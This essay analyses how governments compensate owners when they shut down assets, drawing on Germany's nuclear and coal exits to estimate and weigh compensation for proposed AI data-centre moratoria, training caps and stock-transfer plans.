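Parliament's 2018 remedy required owners to try to sell their unused allowances on reasonable terms before claiming compensation, but did not say which terms they had to accept. The court found this unreasonable in its *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020), because owners had to accept a poor price or risk getting nothing. Vattenfall complained that the rule had forced it to agree to a price of €27.83 a megawatt-hour with E.ON's nuclear subsidiary.

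The remedy had never taken effect. It was to start once the European Commission approved it under EU rules on state subsidies or issued a binding statement that no approval was necessary. The government had relied on an informal, non-binding letter from Commission officials.

In March 2021 the government and the four companies agreed on payments of about €2.43 billion, and the companies promised to drop all their lawsuits. The table shows the split, as given in the environment ministry's summary, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*.

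| Company | For unusable electricity (€m) | For devalued investments (€m) | Total (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | 0 | 1,425 |
| RWE | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Total | 2,285 | 142.5 | 2,427.5 |

The government valued the unusable electricity at €33.22 a megawatt-hour before tax. The ministry's *Bericht zu TOP 14 für die 109. Sitzung des AfU* (2021) explains that this was the profit a typical producer could have made on it. Vattenfall also sold some of its allowances to E.ON for €181 million.

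RWE's €860 million was for a reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich that had been closed since 2001. The payment was less of a windfall than it sounds, because RWE had received the allowance in return for dropping a damages claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrawing its application for a new licence.

Compensating the owners for the cancelled extension at €33.22 a megawatt-hour would have cost taxpayers about €60 billion. That figure overstates the extension's value in 2011, because the profits would have arrived over many years and electricity prices might have fallen. Still, the court kept the bill to a small fraction of the owners' total loss by separating what they had bargained for from what a friendly government had recently given them.

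### Vattenfall's claim under the Energy Charter Treaty

Because Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, it could also seek compensation under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy companies from one member country that invest in another. In May 2012 it claimed €4.7 billion from Germany before an international tribunal (Páez-Salgado 2021, *A Battle on Two Fronts*). RWE and the other German companies could not do the same, because the treaty does not protect investors against their own government.

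UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)* lists claims including indirect expropriation and a breach of "fair and equitable treatment". Most investment treaties promise this treatment, and its breach is often the investor's best argument. Tribunals have read it as a ban on arbitrary or discriminatory measures and on unfair procedures. They have also used it to protect investors' legitimate expectations, especially where a government gave specific assurances. They disagree about whether investors may also expect the general law to stay stable.

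Vattenfall could argue that the 2002 allowances were an assurance and that it was treated worse than E.ON and EnBW. It would have had more trouble basing a claim on the extension, since a few months is a short time to form expectations about the next 12 years.

A treaty claim can also be worth more than a constitutional complaint. The German court considered particular reactors and left lawmakers to set the payment. According to Páez-Salgado, Germany told the tribunal that Vattenfall was inflating its claim by using electricity price forecasts made before the closures, and that the treaty case concerned Vattenfall's investment in a whole energy company.

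The tribunal closed the case in November 2021 under the settlement, without deciding whether Germany had broken the treaty. Shiralkar (2021), in *Vattenfall Dispute Settled*, describes the settlement as leaving the main questions unanswered.

The arbitration lawyer Boué (2021) argues in *Vattenfall vs. Germany* that Germany paid far too much, because investors usually inflate such claims and Vattenfall could not have expected much more than €1.4 billion even if it had won. But the constitutional court had already required Germany to provide relief for electricity that plant owners could no longer generate. RWE, which had no treaty claim against Germany, received the same price per megawatt-hour as Vattenfall, though the arbitration may have pushed that price up for both companies.

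Investors from one EU country can no longer rely on arbitration to bring claims against another EU country. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that arbitration under an investment treaty between two member states was incompatible with EU law. Vattenfall's tribunal continued anyway. But RWE later dropped a claim against the Netherlands over its coal exit after German courts ruled the arbitration inadmissible, according to IISD's *High-profile coal phase-out intra-EU arbitration discontinued*. Germany left the Energy Charter Treaty in December 2023, though the treaty protects investments made before then for another 20 years.

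### Foreign-owned data centres

The Energy Charter Treaty covers only the energy sector, so a data centre's owner would normally need a different treaty, often one between two countries. The amounts at stake are large. Daily Jus' *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* (2026) cites a UN estimate that in 2025 data centres made up more than 20% of the world's greenfield investment (foreign investment in new facilities).

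Recent legal writing suggests that a data centre could qualify for protection under investment treaties. *Technology Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, by Kryvoi, Lightfoot and Nascimbene, explains that tribunals often ask whether the investor contributed resources, took a risk, stayed for some time and benefited the local economy. A data centre fits these criteria much better than an online service with few local assets. Whether data itself counts as an investment is unresolved.

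The law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks this protection might extend to permits, loans and grid access rights, but stresses that it depends on the treaty's wording, the owner's nationality and the timing of the investment. Firms that advise on such claims have a reason to emphasise them, though Quinn Emanuel's competitors say much the same. WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Dispute* (2026) covers treaty claims over government measures that affect overseas projects, and White & Case's *Server wars* lists arbitrary or discriminatory changes to permitting among the possible grounds for a claim.

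Two identical projects could therefore have different protection under a treaty. Prologis is an American company, so it cannot bring a treaty claim against the United States over the vote in Trenton. A foreign developer with the same permits might be able to if its home country had a suitable treaty with the United States, and it could present the permits as specific assurances. But it would have to show more than a loss. A general safety rule that treated local and foreign companies alike and broke no promise would be much harder to challenge than a halt aimed at one approved site.

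A government might also defend an AI rule on national-security grounds. According to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, the outcome would depend on the rule's nature, purpose and effect, and on the treaty's wording. Even if an investor won, it would normally receive money, and the rule would stay in force.

### Lignite deals and hard-coal auctions

Germany's coal law of 2020 required the last coal-fired power plant to close by 2038. It set up separate systems for hard coal and for lignite, a soft brown coal that power companies mine beside their plants.

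RWE and the eastern German company LEAG owned most of the lignite plants, so competitive bidding would have been difficult. The government instead negotiated payments of €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG. *Kosten für die Stilllegung von Kohlekraftwerken im Jahr 2021* (2023), from the renewable-energy supplier Green Planet Energy, puts the payments at €438 per kilowatt of capacity in the first phase of closures and €620 in the second.

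Owners of hard coal plants bid the sum they would accept to close them, and the government favoured the bids that would cut emissions at the lowest cost. The maximum permitted bid fell from €165 per kilowatt in the first auction to €89 in the last, and the law then provided for closing the remaining plants without payment. An owner that held out for a better price therefore risked getting nothing. Green Planet Energy calculates that the government paid €627 million to €729 million to close almost 10 gigawatts in the first five rounds, or €63 to €73 per kilowatt.

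In an auction, the owner of a plant that is about to close anyway can bid very low, so the government may pay for closures it would have got for free. But some of the winning plants were modern, including Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which won in the first round about five years after it began commercial operation.

### Did Germany overpay for lignite?

Critics of the lignite deals argue that the plants were already losing value, mainly because power companies in the EU must buy permits for their carbon emissions. Suppose a plant makes a profit of €100 million a year and closes in 2030 instead of 2038. Its owner appears to lose €800 million, before discounting. But if rising permit prices would have made the plant unprofitable from 2032, the owner loses only €200 million.

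Permit prices rose sharply, from about €25 a tonne in 2020 to more than €80 for much of 2022 and 2023. Lignite plants emit roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the rise added at least €55 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. In October 2022 RWE agreed to stop burning lignite in 2030, eight years early, with no increase in its €2.6 billion compensation. RWE is unlikely to have agreed to this if it expected to make much money from lignite in the 2030s.

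The gap between lignite and hard-coal payments is weaker evidence of overpayment. Lignite owners received roughly six to ten times as much per kilowatt, but their fuel was cheap and their plants ran for more hours, so they had more profit to lose. They also had to restore the land around their mines. High electricity prices during the 2022 energy crisis then made coal plants more valuable for a time. Germany probably overpaid for the later closures, but in 2020 nobody could have calculated by how much.

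The European Commission had the same concern. EU law restricts state aid, meaning government payments that favour particular companies. Damages a state owes for harm it caused are not state aid, as the Federal Constitutional Court noted in 2020, but a negotiated payment can exceed the harm. In March 2021 the Commission opened an investigation into the lignite deals, partly because they compensated for profits expected far in the future. It approved RWE's payment in December 2023.

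Germany later agreed that up to €550 million of LEAG's payment would depend on whether the plants would still have been profitable. A conditional payment avoids the need to forecast permit prices over nearly two decades. It would also suit AI chips, though someone would still have to estimate what an idle chip would have earned.

### What shareholders expected in 2015

An earlier dispute over lignite shows how much investors may count on compensation. In *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations* (2019; published in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management*, 2020), Sen and von Schickfus followed the share prices of RWE and E.ON through three stages of a German climate plan.

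In March 2015 the economy ministry proposed a levy of up to €20 a tonne on emissions above a set limit from power plants more than 20 years old. It would have affected 41% of RWE's lignite capacity and, on the study's estimate, cut RWE's profits by 18%. By July the government had replaced the levy with a plan to pay owners €1.61 billion to put 2.7 gigawatts of lignite capacity in reserve and later close it. Parliament's research service then warned that the payments might break EU state-aid rules, and in September the European Commission said it was considering a formal procedure.

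For each announcement, Sen and von Schickfus used the previous 90 trading days to estimate how a company's shares normally moved with the German stock market. They then measured how far the shares departed from that pattern over the five days around the news. The table shows the average for each stage.

| Stage | RWE | E.ON |
|---|---|---|
| Levy without compensation | +1.2% | +1.1% |
| Levy replaced by paid closures | −0.7% | −1.9% |
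| Payment in doubt | −10.2% | −7.2% |

Only the falls in the last row are statistically significant. Trading in electricity futures jumped on the day news of the levy broke, which suggests that the levy surprised the market, so the lack of reaction to it probably doesn't mean that investors already knew. The study concludes that shareholders cared about losing the plants but had assumed that the government would pay.

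The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the averages. Most of it comes from the Commission's announcement in September, when RWE's shares fell by 15% and E.ON's by 22%. The August news about the research service's warning had no measurable effect on E.ON, and RWE had published disappointing earnings the day before.

It is also hard to attribute E.ON's fall in September to lignite. The government did not plan to put any E.ON plant in the reserve, and lignite plants old enough for the levy made up 8% of E.ON's capacity, compared with 31% of RWE's. In the same few days, a study for the economy ministry found that the companies had set aside too little money to dismantle their reactors, and E.ON abandoned a plan to move its German reactors into a separate company.

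Sen and von Schickfus tried to rule out the reactor news as an explanation by comparing both companies with EnBW, which had reactors but no lignite plants that the levy would have hit. EnBW's shares did not fall significantly. But public bodies own almost all of EnBW, so few of its shares trade and their price is a poor guide to investors' reactions. The comparison also cannot remove the effect of news that concerned E.ON alone.

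The size of the falls raises a further doubt. The study estimates that RWE lost about €2 billion in market value, more than all the owners together were due to receive for the reserve. It suggests that investors had begun to fear a measure without compensation, such as the original levy. But RWE's 15% fall is close to the 18% of profit that the levy would have cost, so investors would have had to think the levy was almost certain to return.

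Shareholders may have stayed calm in March because they expected the levy to fail in parliament, rather than because they expected the government to pay for it. Either belief would have kept share prices steady until September, and the study cannot fully separate the two.

Both readings are a problem for a government that wants the risk of an unpaid ban to discourage investment. If shareholders expect rescue in any form, the threat does not lower the share price, and managers have as much reason to overinvest as if full compensation were promised. Sen and von Schickfus call compensation "almost a self-fulfilling prophecy", because a refusal to pay causes a greater shock when investors have prepared less for a loss. They recommend that governments commit early and credibly to a policy on payment.

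The study is also a reason to be careful when interpreting share prices after an AI rule is proposed. If Nvidia's or Microsoft's shares barely move when a legislator proposes a ban on large training runs, the ban might cost the companies little, or investors might expect Congress to reject it, exempt existing chips or pay compensation.

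## Federal proposals to halt or part-own frontier AI

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed stopping the construction of AI data centres and, separately, giving the public half the stock of large AI companies. Neither plan includes payment to the owners, whereas Germany paid several power companies to close their plants.

### A moratorium with no end date

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), work to build or upgrade an AI data centre "may not commence or proceed" from the day the bill becomes law. The moratorium would end only after Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the gains from AI with the public, and protect electricity customers, the environment and local communities from new data centres. One of those laws would have to expressly lift the moratorium.

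The bill has no exemption for projects under way. It would stop a half-built data centre like the one in Trenton, and a vested right under state law would be no defence against an Act of Congress. Existing sites could keep running and might earn higher rents, but they could not upgrade. The definition of a data centre includes its server racks, so replacing old chips with newer ones would probably count as an upgrade. It is less clear whether replacing a broken server would count as one.

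Owners would also have trouble selling their equipment abroad. The bill bans exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, which at first would probably mean almost every country. Suppose $120 billion of equipment, about three months of purchases by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, has not been installed when the halt begins. If it has a five-year life, each idle year costs the owners about $24 billion.

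A developer could still claim a taking. The Lake Tahoe landowners lost, but the halt they challenged was meant to last only until the agency finished its plan. The proposed moratorium could last as long as Congress disagrees about AI. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed that neither S. 4214 nor an identical House bill had moved beyond committee by the end of August.

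### Half the stock of large AI companies

Sanders released the text of his stock plan on 18 June. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, it would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, computing, AI services or advanced robotics. They would have 90 days to transfer half their equity to a public fund and separate any other businesses. Start-ups that later passed the threshold would owe the same share.

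The summary lists no payment to shareholders. A company with 100 million shares would presumably have to issue another 100 million to the fund, so an investor's $10,000 of stock would fall to about $5,000.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, promises that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. But a fund that owns half of a company bears half of any fall in its value, so the promise is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

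Partial government ownership of AI companies could make a later safety rule harder to adopt. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) warn in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that reduce the value of a company the government partly owns. If a halt cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by 30%, the public would lose $2.1 trillion. The fund's planned 5% annual dividend would fall by $105 billion, or about $300 a person.

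The fund would also use its votes to block decisions it considered harmful, but this might not work at every company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock-market listing, describes a single founders' share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Half of the remaining votes would give the fund only about 25% of the total, and it is unclear how the government would take half of a single share.

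### Is the stock transfer a tax or a taking?

The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that the transfer would be a taking even though Sanders calls it a tax. He reasons that stock is private property, and that seizing half of it is no different in principle from seizing half of a house. He adds that the government wants control of the companies as well as money. If calling a seizure a tax were enough to avoid paying compensation, he argues, the government could take a house and call it a tax payable in land.

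The best reply to a takings claim is that Congress can tax people without compensating them. The Supreme Court has upheld very heavy taxes, and in 2013 it said it was beyond dispute that taxes are not takings. A 1916 decision left room for an exception for taxes so arbitrary that they amount to confiscation, but courts have almost never used it. Sanders' plan sets one rate for every company above a threshold. Collecting the tax in shares could even help the companies, because they would not have to raise trillions of dollars in cash.

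This argument supports a cash tax better than it supports the plan itself. The raisin growers in *Horne* won their case, and they also had to hand over part of what they owned. Letting companies choose between cash and shares would make the levy look much more like a tax, but it might then violate the constitutional requirement that Congress divide "direct" taxes, including those on owning property, among the states by population. Sanders' summary calls the levy an excise, which is exempt from that requirement, but a court might disagree.

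If Somin is right, the government would owe shareholders the market value of their stock. That would cost $7 trillion, more than a year's federal revenue, and defeat the purpose of the plan. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

President Trump has suggested a "partnership" in which the public would receive pieces of the main AI companies. His administration has already acquired stakes in more than 20 companies, mostly in other industries. Somin considers this approach less obviously unconstitutional. But Huddleston and DeHaven point out that companies that need federal contracts and approvals are not negotiating on ordinary market terms.

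### Draft agreements to stop training and monitor chips

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, well below outside estimates of the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Governments would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

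The draft sets out governments' obligations to each other, but its articles don't provide for paying chip owners, so compensation would depend on each country's law. In the United States, an owner would probably have a strong claim only if the government took possession of the chips.

### The cost of three safety rules

None of these proposals comes with an estimate of what owners would lose. The formula from the beginning, value under the old rule minus value in the best use still allowed, can give a rough one for three rules:

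- a cap that stops frontier training but leaves existing models on sale;
- the same cap, plus the withdrawal of the strongest existing models;
- a shutdown of all large AI clusters.

Most of the equipment belongs to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. This estimate assumes that they spend $730 billion in 2026, after about $400 billion in 2025, and that two-thirds goes on servers and networking. If the equipment bought in those two years loses value evenly over five years, it will be worth about $625 billion at the end of 2026. If 65% to 95% of it serves AI, the AI equipment will be worth $400 billion to $600 billion. The other third of the spending, mainly on buildings and power, comes to about $375 billion. At the same AI share, $250 billion to $350 billion of that serves AI, ignoring depreciation, which is slow for buildings.

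Models are harder to value. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The valuation here assumes that American developers together sell $120 billion to $200 billion of AI services a year, that they keep half of that after paying for computing and other costs they could avoid, and that today's models would have kept selling at that rate for one to three years.

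The table shows how much value each rule might destroy. The percentages are assumptions too, with the central figure in brackets. The central totals use $500 billion of equipment, $300 billion of buildings and $150 billion of annual sales for two years.

| | Training cap | Cap and withdrawal | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment value lost | 5–30% (15%) | 10–40% (25%) | 40–85% (65%) |
| Building value lost | 0–10% (5%) | 0–15% (10%) | 20–70% (40%) |
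| Model sales lost | None | 10–60% (30%) | 60–95% (80%) |
| Total loss, low to high | $20bn–$215bn | $46bn–$473bn | $246bn–$1.04tn |
| Total loss, central | $90bn | $200bn | $565bn |

The ranges are wide because the low totals combine all the low assumptions and the high totals combine all the high ones. The estimate for the training cap depends most on how much the chips are worth if they can only run finished models. Each ten percentage points of lost equipment value adds $50 billion to the central estimate.

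The totals leave out equipment that belongs to other companies, such as CoreWeave and SpaceX, but include some equipment abroad that American law might not cover. They also leave out gains, such as the much higher prices that owners of small clusters could charge after a shutdown.

Companies' market values could fall by far more than these totals, because share prices also reflect expected profits from future models. A training cap that cut the value of a company's chips by $10 billion might cut its market value by several times that if shareholders had expected each new model to earn more than the last.

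### Why a commitment is not a loss

Anthropic's filing of 2 November disclosed $895.4 billion in future commitments, mainly for computing. An amendment eight days later raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This figure should not be added to the losses in the table, because Anthropic gets computing power for the money. It loses only the part of the price it can neither avoid paying nor recover by using or reselling the capacity.

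Some of the contracts are easy to end. According to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in total. Either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so a safety halt would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion on this contract, and less if it could still use the computers during those three months.

In the earlier filing, $213.8 billion of the total depended on conditions or came with termination rights. The conditions included the supplier's ability to get financing, premises and regulatory approval. If a moratorium stopped a supplier from building a data centre, Anthropic might owe nothing for it, and the supplier would bear the loss.

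Other contracts are much stricter. Anthropic promised at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity, with some exceptions. If a rule permanently cut the value of that capacity by 15%, Anthropic would lose about $35 billion on the two contracts, before discounting future payments. But Google and Amazon would avoid the same loss on their equipment, so adding the $35 billion to the table would double-count part of it.

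Anthropic had about $69.8 billion in payments due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had about $131 billion on hand. It could make the first year's payments even if its sales stopped, provided it could cut its other costs, but it could not pay everything due by the end of 2030.

### Who would bear the loss

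Shareholders would bear most of the cost of a training cap. Google or Microsoft shareholders would barely notice a $20 billion loss spread across the whole company, but shareholders in a company that only develops models would be much more exposed. Taxpayers would bear up to about a fifth of the loss through tax deductions, as they did with Nvidia's H20 chips.

A shutdown would also affect lenders. Forkast reports that separate companies arranged by Apollo and Blackstone have borrowed $71 billion to buy Google chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom guarantees some of the chips' future value to back about $30 billion of the safest debt. If the chips became almost worthless and Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom could owe money on that debt, and the other lenders would recover little. Chip makers would also lose future orders, with no better claim to compensation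 than Nvidia had for its Chinese sales.

Utilities may have built power lines and substations for data centres that no longer need them. If a data centre's owner had promised minimum payments, it would bear the cost as long as it stayed solvent. Otherwise, households and other businesses might pay through higher electricity bills.

Customers would lose the most if models were withdrawn. They would have to move to weaker models, and some would have to rebuild products that depended on the withdrawn ones. The table counts only developers' losses from this rule and omits everyone else's.

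Since Anthropic's listing, its shareholders have included people who never chose to invest in AI. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, warned that workers, small investors and retirees would bear the losses. He was mainly worried about the company's finances, but a shutdown under a safety rule would hurt the same people.

### Do warnings to investors count as notice?

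Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The filing warns that the company's models might develop too fast for adequate safeguards, making safety incidents and "regulatory intervention" more likely. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and lists possible nationalisation among the political risks.

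These warnings would weaken an argument under *Penn Central* that nobody could have expected a halt, because the government could quote the company's own words. The findings in S. 4214 would add to this evidence, as they quote Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the dangers of AI or the need for regulation. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation and tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity.

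But the warnings do not settle who should bear the loss. American companies must disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and lawyers usually advise them to list every risk they can think of. A warning that covers every possible rule is little evidence of which one was likely. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action", but a company can predict excessive regulation without agreeing to bear its cost.

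The date of an investment also matters. A warning in an October 2026 filing is poor evidence of what Anthropic expected when it signed a contract in 2024, though Amodei's earlier statements may provide that evidence. The filing is much better evidence of what someone expected when buying shares in November 2026. But if a rule restricts the company's models or contracts, the takings claim normally belongs to the company, not to its shareholders.

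Notice matters least when the government takes possession of property. The raisin growers won in *Horne* even though the programme was decades old. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that buying land after a restriction is in force does not automatically defeat a takings claim. A general warning about future rules should count for less than an existing restriction. The risk factors would therefore help the government defend a training cap, but would hardly help it seize chips or stock without paying.

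### Three ways to treat owners in a safety halt

The argument for paying nothing, following Kaplow, is that these companies foresaw the danger and built anyway, and that compensation would encourage others to build too much. Compensation could also be expensive. The central estimate for a shutdown is $565 billion, more than 200 times what Germany agreed to pay its nuclear companies.

However, a company cannot avoid a halt just by being careful. In its filing, Anthropic warns about incidents involving any frontier AI, even if its own models cause no harm. If a competitor's model causes the accident that leads to a ban, the careful developer loses as much as the reckless one. Refusing compensation may therefore discourage investment in the whole industry without rewarding individual companies for safety. Making each company liable for the harm it causes would reward safety better.

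The case for paying owners is that they would be more likely to cooperate. A government that must stop dangerous training quickly needs their help, because they know where their chips are and what the chips are running. Owners who expect to lose everything have more reason to sue or hide equipment. Germany's nuclear companies promised to drop all their lawsuits as part of their settlement, which came ten years after the government ordered the closures.

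Paying owners is mostly a transfer, so it costs society less than the sum they receive. If raising a dollar in tax costs the economy 30 cents, paying owners $90 billion for a training cap costs $27 billion, plus the cost of any overinvestment they made because they expected to be paid. If the cap prevents $10 billion of expected harm a month, the payment would be worth the $27 billion if it brought the cap forward by three months. But paying for existing assets may not win owners' consent, because many care more about the profits they expect from future models.

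A government could instead register the clusters that existed on a past date and promise to buy each one at a preset price if it later ordered a shutdown. The price would fall every few months as the chips aged, much as the maximum bid fell in Germany's hard-coal auctions.

A fixed price protects past investment without encouraging more. Suppose the government fixes compensation for an existing cluster at $6 billion, and its owner then considers building another for $10 billion. If there is a 20% chance of a shutdown soon after the new cluster opens, a promise to pay market value would reduce the owner's expected loss on it by up to $2 billion. The fixed price would not reduce that loss, because the payment stays at $6 billion whatever else the company builds.

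The main difficulty is setting the price. A schedule written in 2025 would probably have set prices too low, because rents for older chips rose unexpectedly in 2026. If the price is too high, owners may keep obsolete chips and hope for a shutdown. Paying the lower of the scheduled price and the market value would prevent this, but someone would then have to estimate what the chips would have been worth without the shutdown.

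The government also could not impose a low price for property it takes, because courts decide what compensation is just. The owner would have to agree to that price in a contract, perhaps in return for an annual fee. Owners would have more reason to sign a contract covering a training cap, for which a court would probably award them nothing, than one covering the seizure of their chips, for which they could expect full market value.

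## How the expected treatment of losses shapes lobbying

Owners who expect full market value for seized chips have little reason to oppose the seizure, but good reason to argue about the price. If they expect no compensation, they have a strong reason to fight the rule itself. Transition policy can therefore affect whether a rule passes and how long it lasts, as well as who bears the loss.

### Assets and political power

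In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), Colgan, Green and Hale describe climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause warming, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal property. Each group wants policies that protect its own assets, usually at the other's expense. The contest becomes "existential" when an owner could lose all of something central to its business or way of life.

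The theory assumes that political power grows with the value of what people own. Owners can spend their money on lobbying. The five largest private oil companies, for example, spend more than $200 million a year lobbying on climate policy. Officials also hesitate to damage an important industry even if nobody lobbies them. A policy that shrinks an industry therefore weakens opposition to the next policy, but after a policy fails, the industry can grow stronger.

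A cap on large training runs would divide AI companies in a similar way. Chip makers would lose future orders, for which they could expect no compensation. Companies that only develop frontier models would lose the profits they expect from the next generation. Either kind of company might not survive the loss. Cloud firms would lose less because they could rent the same chips to customers who run finished models.

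The details of a rule matter more to developers of open-weight models. A cap on model size set above that of their own models would restrict their closed rivals but not them. But a duty to withdraw dangerous models could end their business, since nobody can recall a model that others have already downloaded. Safety vendors, which sell testing, monitoring and security, would gain from a rule requiring those services. They would lose customers if a halt stopped all new models, so they have reason to support regulation but not a halt.

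The comparison with climate is weakest on the side that favours regulation. The owner of a beach house can see its value fall, but most people whom a dangerous AI system might harm own nothing that would lose value before the harm occurs. In *Existential Politics*, Green proposes using tax, finance and trade institutions to create more owners of green assets, who would then defend climate policy. Mandatory independent testing of AI models might similarly create testing companies that would defend AI regulation, though they would also have reason to lobby for more expensive tests.

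AI assets also wear out much faster than oil fields, so their owners may care more about protecting future products than existing equipment. If a cap would cost a company $10 billion on its chips and $40 billion in profits from future models, compensating it in full for the chips would remove only a fifth of its financial reason to oppose the cap.

### What each kind of relief should do

A simple formula gives a prediction for each kind of relief:

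Most an owner would spend on lobbying = change in the rule's chances × loss left after relief

The table applies it to the two-year-old cluster that would lose $1.8 billion from a training ban. It assumes that lobbying can change the probability of a ban by ten percentage points, and that a permanent exemption would add $500 million to the cluster's value by keeping competitors out.

| Expected treatment | Loss left | Most the owner would spend | What else the owner would seek |
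|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | $1.8 billion | $180 million against the ban | Any exemption or delay |
| One-year delay | $1.2 billion | $120 million against | Another year, worth $600 million |
| Half payment | $0.9 billion | $90 million against | A higher price, worth up to $900 million |
| Full payment | None | Nothing | A generous estimate of the loss |
| Permanent exemption | A gain of $0.5 billion | $50 million in favour | Protection of the exemption |

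A delay is likely to lead to requests for more delay, because owners have the same incentive to lobby as each new deadline approaches. An owner that buys new chips in the meantime has even more to protect. Compensation is likely to reduce opposition to the rule and shift the dispute to the amount paid. An exemption is likely to lead incumbents to support a rule that binds only newcomers, and then to resist any attempt to end the exemption.

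Owners may prefer an exemption to a payment of equal value. *Protection as a Commitment Problem* (Davis, 2019) gives the example of an industry threatened by foreign competition. Once the country opens to trade, the industry shrinks and loses political influence, so it cannot be sure that later governments will keep compensating it. It therefore lobbies for protection from imports, although everyone would be better off with permanent payments. An AI company that gave up its clusters in return for ten annual payments would face the same risk, which a single payment at the start would avoid.

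Colgan and colleagues also point out that owners who expect a better offer later have reason to refuse the present one. A government can reduce this problem by making its offers worse over time, as Germany did in its hard-coal auctions.

### Building more to make a ban less likely

The earlier investment example assumed a 20% chance of a ban however much the firm built. But officials may be less willing to close a large plant, because more jobs, customers and lenders depend on it. Suppose that doubling the investment halves the chance of a ban. With I in billions of dollars, a chance of 12.8/I gives 20% for the $64 billion plant and 10% for one that costs $128 billion. A firm that expects no compensation then maximises:

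Expected profit = (1 − 12.8/I) × 20√I − I

The firm would invest about $122 billion, almost twice the efficient amount and more than the $100 billion it would invest if it expected full compensation. The extra investment cuts the chance of a ban to about 10.5% and raises the firm's expected profit from $64 billion to about $76 billion.

Society does much worse because the plant is still dangerous in 20% of cases, but the government now closes it in only about half of them. If a dangerous plant does twice as much harm as it earns, the expected social surplus falls from $64 billion to about $34 billion. Under full compensation, the firm would not care about a ban and would invest $100 billion. The surplus would then be about $46 billion, even if the government remained just as reluctant to close large plants. So if firms can avoid a ban by building larger plants, no compensation can be worse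 for society than full compensation.

That result depends on a single firm being able to affect the government's decision. In a competitive industry, each company would pay the full cost of its extra building but share the protection with its rivals, so it would build less to gain protection. More building may also make a rule more likely. If the chance of a ban were still 20% at $64 billion but rose in proportion to investment, the firm would invest only about $40 billion.

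The data-centre moratoria fit this second version better, since towns restricted the buildings as more of them arrived. Frontier models may be different, because each new customer who depends on a model gives officials another reason to leave it on sale. Nobody has measured either effect for AI.

A company may also build early to secure a larger share of future rights. Governments that limit carbon emissions, fishing or water use often allocate permits by past use. In *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, Costello and Grainger show that firms adjust how much they extract before the limit begins if they expect permits to be allocated this way. If companies expected a government to cap national training capacity and allocate it by existing capacity, they would have reason to buy chips they did not yet need.

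### How American utilities accepted competition

The restructuring of the US electricity industry in the 1990s is a useful test of the prediction about payment. At the time, most Americans bought power from a private company with a local monopoly. State regulators set its prices high enough to cover its approved costs and a reasonable profit. Reform would let other companies generate and sell power, so prices would depend on the market instead.

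In *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring*, Borenstein and Bushnell (2015) argue that the main political motive for restructuring was to shift costs rather than improve efficiency. Many regions had spare power plants and natural gas was cheap, so an extra unit of electricity cost little to produce. But customers were still paying for expensive plants and contracts from earlier decades. Large industrial users saw they could save money by buying directly from the wholesale market. That would leave others to bear the old costs, and the share prices of some of the largest utilities fell sharply.

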